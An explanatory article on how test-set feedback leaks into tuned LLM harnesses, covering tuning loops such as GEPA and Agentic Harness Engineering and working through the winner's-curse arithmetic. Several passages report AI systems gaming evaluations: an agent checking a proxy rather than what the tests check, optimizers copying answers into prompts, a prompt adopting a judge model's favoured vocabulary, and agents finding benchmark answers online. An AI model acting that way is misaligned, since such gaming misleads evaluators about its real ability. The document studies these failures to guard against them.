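# How Test-Set Feedback Leaks into AI Systems Whose Prompts, Samplers, Verifiers and Selectors Are Tuned Together

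## The parts of an inference-time system and how they are tuned

A large language model generates text by running its input through billions of numbers called weights, which normally stay fixed after training. Retraining is expensive, and people who use a commercial model often cannot change its weights. They can still change the system around the model: the instructions it receives, how many answers it produces, how those answers are checked, and how one is chosen. Developers have long made these changes by hand, but programs increasingly make them, and many of these programs are themselves language models. They test a variant on tasks with known answers, measure the score, and try another.

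If the tasks used to tune a system also supply its final score, the score partly reflects those particular tasks and can overstate how well the system will do on others. To see where this problem enters, we need to know which parts of the system can be tuned and what information flows back during tuning.

Researchers call everything around the model its *harness*. *VERSE* (2026), a paper on automatic harness editing, includes prompts, tools, memory and control flow in the harness, and *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) adds the code that coordinates them. Sampling, verification and selection also belong there. The harness and the model, with its fixed weights, together make up the *system*, and a score measures the whole system. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a result depends on the whole inference procedure,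 so a score for "the model" alone leaves out much of what produced it.

### One problem, from prompt to answer

One example problem, in the style of a school mathematics competition, is to count the positive integers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The correct answer is 400.

The **prompt** is the text given to the model along with the problem. It may be a single line asking for an integer, or it may include worked examples, advice such as "try a smaller case first", and a required format for the final answer. A system that calls the model several times, say once to write a search query and once to summarize the results, has a prompt for each call. Developers can adjust the wording, examples and length of each prompt.

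The **sampler** turns the model's probabilities into text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the sampler draws from that distribution. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the distribution. Near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most likely token, and higher values produce more variety. The top-p setting limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total. The developer also decides how many complete attempts to generate and how long each may run, or can replace independent attempts with a search that extends promising partial solutions and drops the rest. Suppose the sampler here draws eight attempts. Three give 400 as the answer. Four give 301, the result of subtracting the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 5 without adding back the multiples of 10, which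 were subtracted twice. One reaches the length limit without giving an answer.

The **verifier** scores or accepts attempts while the system is running, without the answer key. For this problem, a few lines of code could count the integers. For a programming task, a verifier might compile the code and run some tests of its own. Many problems allow no such exact check, so the verifier is often a second model that reads an attempt and returns a score. The developer can change its prompt, its pass mark and which model is used. Suppose it gives the three correct attempts 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the four wrong ones 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

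The **selector** turns the attempts and their scores into one answer. Majority vote returns the most frequent answer among the attempts that produced one, here 301, which is wrong. Best-of-N returns the attempt with the highest verifier score, here 400. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer and returns the one with the highest total, here 400, with 2.2 against 1.7 for 301. A verifier-constrained rule discards attempts that score below the pass mark, then chooses among the rest. How a rule breaks ties and what it returns when nothing usable remains are also adjustable, and Hariri and colleagues point out that a complete rule must specify both.

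Majority vote is the usual selector in competition mathematics, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of inference-time methods in one such contest. Condorcet's theorem justifies it. If each attempt is right more than half the time and the errors are independent, the majority converges on the right answer as attempts accumulate. But attempts from one model are not independent, because they can share errors, as the four attempts that made the same mistake did. If the average correlation between errors is ρ, N attempts carry about as much information as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight attempts carry about as much information as 2.6 independent ones.

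A *configuration* is one complete choice of prompt, sampler, verifier and selector. There is good reason to tune these parts together, because the best prompt can depend on how many samples the system draws. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) describes a case on the MATH benchmark in which one prompt does best with few samples, but another overtakes it under majority vote as the number grows. A developer who first fixed the prompt by its accuracy on single attempts would have picked the wrong one for a system that votes over many samples.

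*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by whether they change the system's lasting state, such as its prompts or memory, or use more computation on each task. Tuning a configuration usually does both. A better prompt carries over from task to task, while extra samples and verifier calls must be run again for each one.

### The tuning loop

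Tuning repeats a short cycle until the budget runs out. A *proposer* suggests a configuration. The system runs with it on tasks whose answers the developer knows, and each run gets a score. The loop then keeps or rejects the configuration, and the proposer uses the results to suggest the next one.

The proposer can be a researcher with a short list of options. In *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), the researchers compared prompts, a temperature setting, voting and a candidate verifier on 16 development items, then froze the winning configuration. The proposer can also be a simple learning rule. *A Control System, a Dataset, and a Recipe* (2026) uses one to set six levers (prompt style, tool use, memory, planning depth, verification and the number of steps allowed), and the rule shifts toward settings that have received higher rewards. Both kinds of proposer choose among existing options,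 whereas a language model can write new ones and read why a run failed.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), short for Genetic-Pareto, presents a proposer of this sort for prompts. It changes only the prompts and leaves the weights and control flow fixed. The experiments also keep the sampler settings fixed, with a temperature of 0.6 for the open model Qwen3 8B and 1.0 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini.

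GEPA needs two sets of labelled tasks, one to learn from and one to choose with. It begins with a pool containing only the original system, which it scores on every task in the choosing set. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The optimizer picks a parent from the pool. It does not simply take the best average. For each task in the choosing set it finds the candidates with the highest score on that task, drops any candidate that another one dominates, and draws from the remainder with odds proportional to the number of tasks each one leads.
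2. It picks one of the system's prompts to revise, in rotation.
3. It runs the parent on three tasks from the learning set and records everything the system wrote along the way.
4. A "reflection" model receives the current prompt, these records, the scores and written feedback, and drafts a new prompt.
5. The system runs again on the same three tasks. If the score has gone up, the new candidate joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole choosing set. Otherwise it goes no further.

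When its budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average score on the selection set. Most of that budget goes to scoring candidates on this set rather than to learning.

The written feedback contains far more information than a score. For code, it can include the compiler's error messages. For HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several Wikipedia articles, it lists the relevant documents that the system has yet to find. The reflection model has standing instructions to pick out "all niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put it in the prompt. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the original prompt for the second search query was one line long, while the optimized one has headings, a strategy section and a sample query about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The proposer therefore sees the learning tasks in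 full, but the choosing tasks influence it only through the scores that determine which candidates survive and which become parents.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, let the proposer edit much more. Their system is a coding agent, a model that does a job by issuing commands on a computer. Its harness is a folder containing seven kinds of files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, the tools' code, middleware (code that intercepts the agent's calls to the model and to its tools), skills that the agent loads when it needs them, settings for sub-agents, and long-term memory. The harness starts with little more than a single tool for running shell commands.

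The loop runs for ten rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, each with official tests that decide whether an attempt passes. Each round starts with two attempts at every task. A model called the Agent Debugger reads the records and writes a report on each task, stating whether the attempts passed and why, along with an overview of the whole benchmark. Another model, the Evolve Agent, reads the reports, checks the raw records when needed, and edits the files. With each edit it must submit a note that lists the evidence of failure, the supposed cause, the tasks it expects to fix and the tasks it might break. After the next round, the loop compares these predictions with the tasks whose results changed, reverts edits that did not work, and gives the verdicts to the Evolve Agent. The loop keeps the harness with the highest share of passing attempts.

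In one of the 89 tasks, the agent must rebuild a database from a damaged log of recent changes, and the official tests compare every field of the result with the true table. With the starting harness, one attempt passed and one failed. In the failed attempt, the agent guessed the missing rows from a pattern, overlooked changes to existing rows, and then checked only that the number of entries looked right. The Agent Debugger classified this as an example of a broader failure, in which an agent checks a proxy for success instead of what the tests will check. The next round of edits added eight rules, four of which applied to this task.

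The Evolve Agent cannot alter the official tests, the run records or the model's settings, including temperature. Its instructions also forbid task-specific logic and reconstructing the tests from the records. The official tests, which Lin and colleagues call the "verifier", are not a verifier in the sense used above, because they contain the answer key and a deployed agent would not have them. The loop did build something closer to a verifier, a piece of middleware that makes the agent check its own work before it finishes.

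The proposer's own instructions stay fixed in these two loops, but in *VERSE* the optimizer also revises its own prompts, tools and notes between rounds.

### What a score estimates

The conventional way to avoid tuning a machine learning system to the tasks that grade it is to divide the tasks. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states the rule: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set." When a tuning loop comes between training and testing, the tasks are usually divided into three sets. The *search set* holds labelled tasks whose results the proposer may use freely. The *validation set* is used to choose among candidates. The *test set* should be used only to measure the finished system.

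GEPA uses a search set for learning and a validation set for choosing, and its experiments keep a separate test set. For HotpotQA, these sets contain 150, 300 and 300 questions respectively. For AIME, an American mathematics examination, the 90 questions from 2022 to 2024 are split evenly between search and validation, and the 30 questions from 2025 form the test set. Ursekar and colleagues' benchmark also keeps its test data separate. An optimizer edits and evaluates a harness within a fixed budget, then submits one final candidate to be graded on a held-out partition. Agentic Harness Engineering uses the same 89 tasks to produce failure reports, select the best harness and calculate the headline score. Lin and colleagues then run the finished harness, unchanged, on a different benchmark and with other models to test whether the gains carry over.

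Even an untouched test set gives only an estimate of a system's performance beyond its own questions. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system usually wants the generalized figure, which is also the stated target of tuning. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, define their goal as the highest expected score over a distribution of tasks, within a limit on the number of runs.

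How far a score is likely to stray from that expected value is a question for ordinary sampling theory. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions of a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the *standard error* measures the typical size of that variation. When every task counts as simply right or wrong, and the system gets a share s of n independent tasks right, the standard error is

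SE = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

The interval within 1.96 standard errors of the score will contain the true value about 95% of the time. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. A system that gets 8 of 16 development items right has a standard error of 12.5 points, and its interval runs from roughly 25% to 75%.

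This variation comes from both the draw of questions and the randomness of the model's answers. Running each question several times reduces only the variation from the answers. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from zero to one, a second run per question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. GEPA's AIME test runs each of its 30 questions five times, which makes the score steadier but doesn't reduce the variation that comes from the draw of those 30 questions.

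The difference between two configurations' scores is less noisy when both are tested on the same tasks. They tend to do badly on the same ones, so part of the chance error cancels. If their question-by-question scores have a correlation of 0.5 and both configurations are measured equally precisely, the difference has the same standard error as either score alone. With no correlation, it would be about 1.4 times as large.

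Suppose a developer has 200 test tasks and wants to tune the system that solved the counting problem. The developer can choose from 5 prompts, 4 sampler settings (8 or 16 attempts, at a temperature of 0.6 or 1.0), 3 verifiers and 4 selectors: best-of-N, a weighted vote, a vote among the attempts the verifier accepts, and a vote among the four it scores highest. The list leaves out plain majority vote because it ignores the verifier, which would make some configurations identical. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 240 configurations. Suppose also that none of these choices makes any difference, so every configuration has a true accuracy of exactly 60% on new tasks. The developer runs each configuration once on all 200 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points.

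## What it means for test feedback to leak into the final system

The developer will keep the configuration with the highest of those 240 scores. But all 240 configurations are equally good, so only luck separates their scores, and a different 200 tasks would probably have put another configuration on top. *Leakage* is this dependence of the finished system on the particular tasks used to measure it.

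Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, write the tuner as a function. In slightly simplified notation,

ĉ = T(S, U),

where S is the set of tasks the tuner consults, U is the tuner's own randomness, and ĉ is the configuration it returns. If S also supplies the reported score, the same tasks shape the system and grade it. Leakage occurs when ĉ and S are statistically dependent, so that knowing which configuration came back tells us something about which tasks were in S. If the developer fixes the configuration before running anything on S, there is no leakage. The paper also separates two questions that a score might answer. One is which candidate looked best on the tuning tasks. The other is how well the system would do on fresh tasks if someone ran the same tuning procedure again and deployed the result. A leaked score answers only the first.

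Held-out data gives a sound estimate of a predictor's accuracy because the predictor is independent of that data, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. The usual confidence interval around a test score relies on the same independence.

A score is leaked if the system was tuned using feedback from the same set the score is measured on. GEPA avoids this by reporting scores on a separate test set, while Agentic Harness Engineering reports a leaked headline score.

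### Dependence and harm

The harm from leakage is the *optimism gap*, a system's score on the reused test set minus its expected score on fresh data, meaning tasks from the same source that were not used in tuning. Ordinary sampling error averages to zero over many draws of test tasks, but tuning on the test set makes the average gap positive because it favours configurations that scored well on those tasks by chance.

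Tuning can improve a system and still leave an optimism gap. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 60% before tuning, and afterwards scores 70% on the reused set and 66% on fresh tasks. Its true accuracy has risen by 6 points, and its optimism gap is 4 points.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a ceiling on the average gap. It uses *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, which is zero only when the two are independent. For n independent tasks scored right or wrong,

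average gap ≤ √( I / (2n) ),

where I is the mutual information between the test set and the finished configuration, measured with natural logarithms. A choice among k configurations can carry at most ln k. Suppose a developer uses the test set only to choose between two prompts, so that I is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. With 200 tasks, the average gap cannot exceed 4.2 percentage points. With 10,000 tasks, it cannot exceed 0.6. In the larger test the tasks still picked the prompt, so there is leakage, but it has almost no effect on the score.

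A choice can depend heavily on the test data without biasing the reported score. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, showed that the bias depends on how closely the choice is tied to the chance errors in the candidates' scores, not to the data as a whole. In one of their examples, a researcher measures many biomarkers, keeps the one with the highest variance and reports its mean. When the data are normally distributed, sample means and variances are independent, so the reported mean is unbiased even though the data fully determined the choice. Similarly, a developer could run several configurations on the test tasks and keep the one that uses the fewest tokens. If token counts are unrelated to the chance errors in the scores, the chosen configuration's accuracy has no optimism gap on average.

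The gap also shrinks when one candidate is clearly the best, because it would score highest on almost any set of tasks. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, only one of which had a real effect. As that effect grew, the choice depended less on noise and the bias fell.

### Three routes into the system

Test feedback leaks in most simply when a developer chooses among finished candidates. The developer with 240 configurations wrote the whole list before seeing any results, so only the final choice depends on the test tasks. Dwork and colleagues note that correcting for the number of candidates tested is easy when the candidates are known and independent of the test set.

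A tuning loop also designs new candidates after seeing earlier results. Dwork and colleagues describe this as a sequence of steps, each of which takes the same data and the outputs of all earlier steps. From the second step on, the tasks have already influenced the candidate they are about to test. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) says that the candidates "become functions of the evaluation set". Standard corrections for multiple testing no longer suffice, because they assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates. Drawing new tasks for every round would remove this problem, although the loop would still have to correct for the number of candidates and rounds.

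The third route is writing the content of particular tasks into the prompt or code. In *Vestrum*, Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) tune harnesses on one to ten very long tasks. They observe that with so few tasks, the easiest way to raise the score is to copy the tasks' "answers, names or paths" into the harness. Their optimizer therefore filters each proposed change before running it. A language model reviews the change, and a simple program looks for task-specific strings. On PathBench, which compares an agent's cell-type labels with those of experts, the reviewer rejected 5 of 19 proposals. The filter bars changes that state a fact about a development task but allows those that address a mistake that can recur on any repair job. For example, a change may tell the agent to write down what must stay true, and a script to check it, before it first edits a program.

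Answers can be copied into prompts without any instruction to copy them. *AgentGrad* (2026), a method for tuning the prompts of several cooperating agents, uses hints that contain correct answers. A judge model found answer content in 22.4% of the intermediate labels produced with these hints and in 11.5% of the feedback notes on single examples, but in none of the more general notes distilled from them. Even so, 3 of the 48 final prompts contained material from particular tasks, which could also have come from the worked examples the optimizer sees. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) describes an optimizer that writes guidelines for a second model, which in turn writes the prompts. Without a constraint, the optimizer drifted towards guidelines that enforce the reference answer. It overvalued guidelines under which the second model had accidentally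 revealed answers, though it never instructed that model to copy them. The paper's main check measures the overlap between prompt and answer, and misses prompts that contain only the conclusion.

These audits looked for copying from the tuning tasks, which inflates a reported score only if the score comes from those same tasks. That was a concern for Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) in *Meta-Harness*, where a coding agent rewrites harness programs after consulting the code, scores and run records of earlier attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2, they used the same 89 tasks to search for harnesses and to report results, then inspected the harnesses by hand and checked them for task-specific strings. They note that hard-coded rules are easier to spot in code than in a model's weights. But an audit of the text cannot detect the other two routes. A general rule, such as one that gives slow commands more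 time, may have survived only because it happened to suit these 89 tasks, and its wording would not show that.

### Problems that resemble leakage

Benchmark answers can get into a model's weights if they were in its training data. *Glasseek* (2026), a study of search agents, calls this *internal leakage*, and calls it *external leakage* when an agent finds benchmark answers on the web while it works. Its harness flags requests to benchmark-related sites, and a model then checks whether the returned page closely matches the question. Several models were noticeably less accurate once the harness blocked these paths.

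Both problems can occur without a tuning loop. Memorized answers usually help the untuned system too, whereas tuning feedback can inflate only the tuned system's score. To distinguish the two causes, a developer can compare both systems on the old tasks and on fresh ones of similar difficulty. If both scores drop by the same amount on the fresh tasks, contaminated training data is the more likely cause. If the tuned system's score drops more, feedback has probably leaked. The comparison is imperfect because the tuned prompt may also draw out memorized answers that the original did not.

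A flawed scorer causes a different problem. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a production system in which a judge model rated the rationales for identified defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge rated highly, while the precision of defect identification did not change. Fresh tasks would not expose this, because the judge would presumably rate the same vocabulary highly there too. The optimism gap could therefore be zero even though the system was no better at finding defects. Detecting the problem takes a better scorer. *HarnessTTT* (2026), a method that tunes harnesses for scientific discovery, groups exploiting the evaluator and using off-limits information as "leakage", but the two need different checks.

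A clean score can also fail to predict performance in deployment when the deployment tasks come from a different source than the test tasks. *Turbo Harness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of software bugs from 25 Python repositories, with two training issues and two test issues from each. The tuner has no access to the test issues, but it uses other issues from the same repositories. The score is a fair estimate of performance on further issues in those 25 repositories, and the paper states that it does not measure performance on unfamiliar repositories.

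Some systems are supposed to learn from the task in front of them. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of games whose rules and goals the player must discover by playing. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents revise their own harness during each game. With Claude Opus 4.8, the average score across 25 games was 77.5, against 43.3 with a fixed harness. Each harness was shaped by feedback from the game it was scored on, but this is legitimate because adapting is part of what the benchmark measures, and a new game would give the agent the same kind of feedback. A coding benchmark's official tests are different because a deployed agent would not have them.

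Lee and colleagues defend their use of the 89 tasks on related grounds. They treat Terminal-Bench 2 as a "discovery problem", where the aim is to find a harness that does better on a hard public benchmark. They call the approach standard practice and add that splitting such a small, expensive benchmark would weaken the search. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) follows their example on an updated version of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues object that the practice violates the standard separation between training and test data.

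The defence works when people want the solution itself. A better mathematical construction, for example, is useful even if it doesn't solve other problems. But few people need those 89 command-line tasks solved again. The score correctly describes what the harness achieved on them, but it is subject to leakage when used to estimate performance on other command-line work.

### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply when a proposer reads test records directly. It is harder when the contact is slight or indirect. Suppose a developer builds an entire system on other data and uses the test labels only to set the selector's threshold, or pass mark. This is leakage, because other test tasks could have led to another threshold, but it is usually mild. Russo and Zou give a bound that fits the simplest version, in which the system has one answer per task and the score counts correct decisions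 to accept or reject it. If we treat the answers and verifier scores as fixed and the labels as subject to chance, the average gap is at most

√( (ln n + 1) / (2n) ).

This upper bound is 12.5 points for 200 tasks and 2.3 points for 10,000. The actual gap should be well below it, because neighbouring thresholds accept nearly the same answers and so get nearly the same score.

Avoiding the problem also takes little extra data. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains a verifier for agents that operate computers, lists three places where evaluation data can leak into the verifier: its training data, the search for its prompts, and the regression that produces its scores. It runs its prompt searches on separate reference sets, one of which has about 20 human-labelled examples. A developer could also fit a threshold on separate data.

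Test feedback still leaks when the developer sees only total scores. Picking the candidate with the highest total requires no other information, so the first route is unaffected. Xu and Raginsky show that when a system depends on the test set only through the candidates' scores, the bound based on those scores equals the bound based on the whole test set. The developer can also still redesign the system. Sun and colleagues point out that even just accepting or rejecting a candidate reveals something about the test set.

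Hiding the details makes copying much harder, but it also limits the search. In a text-classification experiment, Lee and colleagues gave one proposer the earlier code and scores, and gave another the full run records as well. The best harness reached 41.3% accuracy without the full records and 56.7% with them. Both scores were measured on the search tasks, so they do not show how much of the difference came from better diagnosis and how much from a closer fit to those tasks.

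Another developer keeps the test set out of the tuning loop, runs the finished system on it once, and gets a disappointing score. The developer then chooses new validation data, tunes again, tests again and reports the second score. No proposer saw a test task, but the final system still depends on the test set, because the developer would have stopped if the first score had happened to be higher. Dwork and colleagues count stopping conditions and decisions by a human analyst as ways of reusing held-out data.

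A single retry does little harm. Suppose both systems have a true accuracy of 60% and the test set has 200 tasks. The developer reports the first score if it is above 60%, and otherwise reports the second. If the chance errors in the two scores were independent, the reported score would average about 61.4%. These errors are probably correlated because both systems face the same tasks, and a correlation of 0.5 would halve the 1.4-point excess to 0.7 points. The harm grows if the developer keeps retrying until the result is good, or picks validation tasks that resemble the test tasks the system failed.

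Leakage can also pass from one project to the next. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, notes that results can become dependent when several studies use the same data. *Turbo Harness* deliberately reuses material from an earlier project. It takes the archive of a completed Meta-Harness search and records which candidate harnesses solved each task and which failed. It uses a language model to explain the differences, then condenses the explanations into a playbook with another call. The playbook for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89-task benchmark, contains six strategies and nine warnings. A small model then takes the playbook and each new task as input and adjusts the harness to suit the task.

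Condensing the logs does not remove their dependence on the tasks. A playbook made only from the archive cannot contain more information about those tasks than the archive does, but it may preserve the part that matters. Whether test feedback leaks therefore depends on which tasks went into the archive. Turbo Harness divides the benchmark into 45 training tasks and 44 test tasks, and uses only the training tasks for the search, the playbook and the small model's training, so its test set is valid. If its playbook had come from a search over all 89 tasks, any 44 set aside afterwards would not have been a valid test set, even if the new project had never run on them.

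Test feedback can also leak in less visibly, through the harness a project starts from. Turbo Harness lists Terminus-KIRA, a publicly available harness, among its defaults for this benchmark, and Lee and colleagues cite that harness's write-up as an example of repeated tuning on Terminal-Bench. Splitting the tasks later cannot undo earlier tuning on the full set. Agentic Harness Engineering can bring in such tuning more directly, because it normally includes an agent that looks for harnesses already tuned to the benchmark. Wang and colleagues switched that agent off in their experiments so that any gain would come from the loop itself.

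Finally, the proposer may be a language model whose pretraining data included the benchmark. It can then write a prompt that covers what the test tasks need before it receives any scores. Sun and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee against false improvements, but it assumes that the test set is independent of everything that shapes the search, and this proposer violates that assumption from the first round. Withholding scores will not help, because the cause is contaminated training data rather than test feedback. The result can still look just like feedback leakage. The benchmark content ends up in the harness, where it can help even an answering model that was not trained on the benchmark, and only the tuned system's score will drop on fresh tasks. The safeguard is a test set written after the proposer's training data was collected.

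## Why the best of many configurations scores too high

When a developer chooses from a list of configurations written before any testing, we can calculate the optimism gap in advance. The developer in the earlier example has 240 configurations, all with a true accuracy of 60%, and keeps the one that scores highest on 200 tasks. On average, that highest score will be almost 70%. This upward bias in the winner's score is called the *winner's curse*, named after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

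### The size of the bias

Suppose K configurations share the same true accuracy p. Each observed score is then the truth plus a chance error:

score of configuration k = p + SE × Z_k,

where SE is the standard error and Z_k is the chance error measured in standard errors. With 200 tasks, Z_k closely follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each Z_k averages zero, but picking the highest score means picking the largest Z_k, and the largest of several draws averages more than zero. If the errors are independent,

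bias of the winner's score = SE × κ,

where κ is the average of the largest of K standard normal draws. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give κ as 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. For 240 draws it is about 2.8. A single error of more than 2.5 standard errors turns up only about once in 160 draws, but with 240 draws one or two are to be expected.

The standard error in the example is 3.5 points, so the winner's score is too high by 9.7 points on average. With 16 configurations, the bias would be 6.1 points. The usual 95% interval around a winning score of 69.7% runs from about 63% to 76% and misses the true accuracy of 60%.

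Many accounts of the winner's curse replace κ with √(2 ln K), which comes from a short argument. For any positive number t,

e^(t × E[max Z]) ≤ E[e^(t × max Z)] ≤ E[e^(tZ_1) + … + e^(tZ_K)] = K × e^(t²/2).

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. The second holds because one positive term cannot exceed the sum of all of them. The last step uses the known average of e^(tZ) for a normal variable. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

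E[max Z] ≤ (ln K)/t + t/2,

and the right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln K), where it equals √(2 ln K).

The formula is therefore an upper bound on κ, which approaches it only slowly as K grows. For 4 candidates the formula gives 1.67, while the true value is 1.03, and Hu and Tang warn that it works as an approximation only for large K. For the 240 configurations it gives 11.5 points. Xu and Raginsky's information bound gives nearly the same figure, 11.7 points, with ln 240 as the most information the choice can carry.

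The next table builds up the developer's list one component at a time, still assuming equally good configurations, independent errors and 200 tasks.

| Components varied | Configurations | Expected bias (points) | Ceiling from √(2 ln K) (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 prompts | 5 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| and 4 sampler settings | 20 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| and 3 verifiers | 60 | 8.0 | 9.9 |
| and 4 selectors | 240 | 9.7 | 11.5 |

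Each new component multiplies the number of configurations, but the bias grows much more slowly. The logarithm turns the product 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 into a sum, and the square root slows the growth further. Adding the four selectors quadruples the number of configurations but adds only 1.7 points to the bias. Doubling that number to 480 would add about three quarters of a point more.

Adding tasks usually reduces the bias more than shortening the list of configurations does. The bias is proportional to the standard error, so using 800 tasks instead of 200 would halve it to 4.9 points, while using only 50 would double it to about 19.

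### Candidates that share errors or differ in quality

The 240 configurations all face the same 200 tasks, so their errors are not independent. Suppose the errors of any two configurations have a correlation of ρ. Each error then splits into a shared part C and a part E_k that belongs to one configuration:

Z_k = √ρ × C + √(1 − ρ) × E_k.

The shared part lifts or lowers every score equally, so it cannot affect which configuration wins, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts compete, which gives

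bias of the winner's score = SE × √(1 − ρ) × κ.

A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias, from 9.7 points to 4.9. The error that the configurations share still makes the reported score less certain, because the whole test set may be easier or harder than usual, but it raises the score as often as it lowers it.

Tuning components together probably makes the configurations' scores strongly correlated. Two configurations that differ only in their selector share a prompt, sampler and verifier, so they tend to fail on the same tasks. The lower rows of the table therefore overstate the bias more than the top row does.

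A simulation by Zhang and colleagues provides a check on these formulas. Every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and the test had 500 tasks of varying difficulty. The winner's score was too high by 1.5 points with 3 candidates, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50. For 50 candidates, the √(2 ln K) formula predicts 6.1 points and the exact expected maximum predicts 4.9. The shared difficulty of the tasks gives any two candidates' scores a correlation of about 0.23. Allowing for this lowers the exact prediction to 1.6 points for 3 candidates, 3.0 for 10 and 4.3 for 50.

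The same simulation shows how this bias can make a team appear to have the better system only because it tried more versions. When one system picked the best of 50 candidates and an equally good rival picked the best of 3, the first scored higher in 94% of trials. With 3 candidates each, it scored higher in 48%. When the two systems were tested on separate tasks instead of the same ones, the system with more candidates still scored higher in 71% to 88% of trials, depending on how many candidates each had.

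Real candidates also differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and e the standard error that comes from their separate errors. When both follow bell curves, the winner's average lead over the typical candidate is κ × √(s² + e²), and the genuine share of that lead is

s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose the 240 configurations have true accuracies with a spread of 3.5 points around 60%, and independent chance errors with the same spread. On average, the winner will score about 74% but have a true accuracy of about 67%. Luck accounts for half of its 14-point lead over the average configuration, so the optimism gap is about 7 points, compared with 9.7 when all the configurations have the same true accuracy. Hu and Tang point out that this calculation is the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict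 how much of a selected parent's advantage will reappear in its offspring.

Even a single candidate can be subject to the winner's curse if the developer keeps it only when it beats the existing system. Hu and Tang work out a case in which a change makes the system worse by one standard error of the measured effect. The developer usually measures a loss and rejects the change, but about 16% of the time the changed system scores higher by chance and the developer accepts it. The measured effect of an accepted change is then too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. If the standard error is 3.5 points, a change that lowers the true score by 3.5 points appears, when accepted, to raise it by 1.8 points on average.

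### Evidence from tuned systems

Hu and Tang tested the theory on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model received its current instruction and four failures, then wrote four new versions. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting customers' banking queries (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also scored every version on 600 held-out tasks so they could separate luck from quality.

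To isolate the effect of a single choice, the researchers took the four finished candidates from each round and divided the held-out tasks into two groups. They picked the best candidate on one group and measured its lead over the average candidate on both. With 16 tasks in the first group, only 1% to 51% of the winner's lead carried over to the second, depending on the model and the task. Across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 tasks, the theory's predictions of this share were off by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the researchers used the actual distribution of the candidates' quality, and by 6.4 points when they assumed a bell curve. An occasional very bad rewrite widens the spread of true accuracies, so the bell-curve formula overestimates how much of the winner's lead is real.

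The four rewrites also shared much of their noise. Errors specific to each rewrite made up about 44% to 60% of the noise variance in their measured gains over the current instruction. By the formula above, this reduces the bias to between two thirds and three quarters of what it would be if the errors were independent.

In a second check, the researchers examined the 72 changes accepted in the first round of complete runs, before any earlier result could have shaped the candidates. With 16 selection tasks, the measured gains overstated the held-out gains by an average of 9.1 points, and the theory predicted 9.0. With 64 tasks the figures were 3.2 and 3.8, and with 256 they were 0.1 and 1.3. The theory's errors were larger in some individual settings. On Banking77 with 16 tasks, the overstatement was 12.9 points, compared with a prediction of 7.0. Each setting had only a few accepted changes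 with 16 tasks, so these results support the theory on average but do not show that it can correct an individual score.

A developer who has kept task-by-task results can estimate how much of a winner's lead is real. Disagreements between candidates on individual tasks show how much noise to expect, and subtracting that noise from the total spread of scores leaves the spread of true quality. With 16 selection tasks, shrinking the winners' leads to the estimated real share brought their average score to within 0.6 points of their held-out average, compared with 5.0 points before the correction. But the share estimated from a single run was rough, with a standard deviation of 12 to 21 percentage points.

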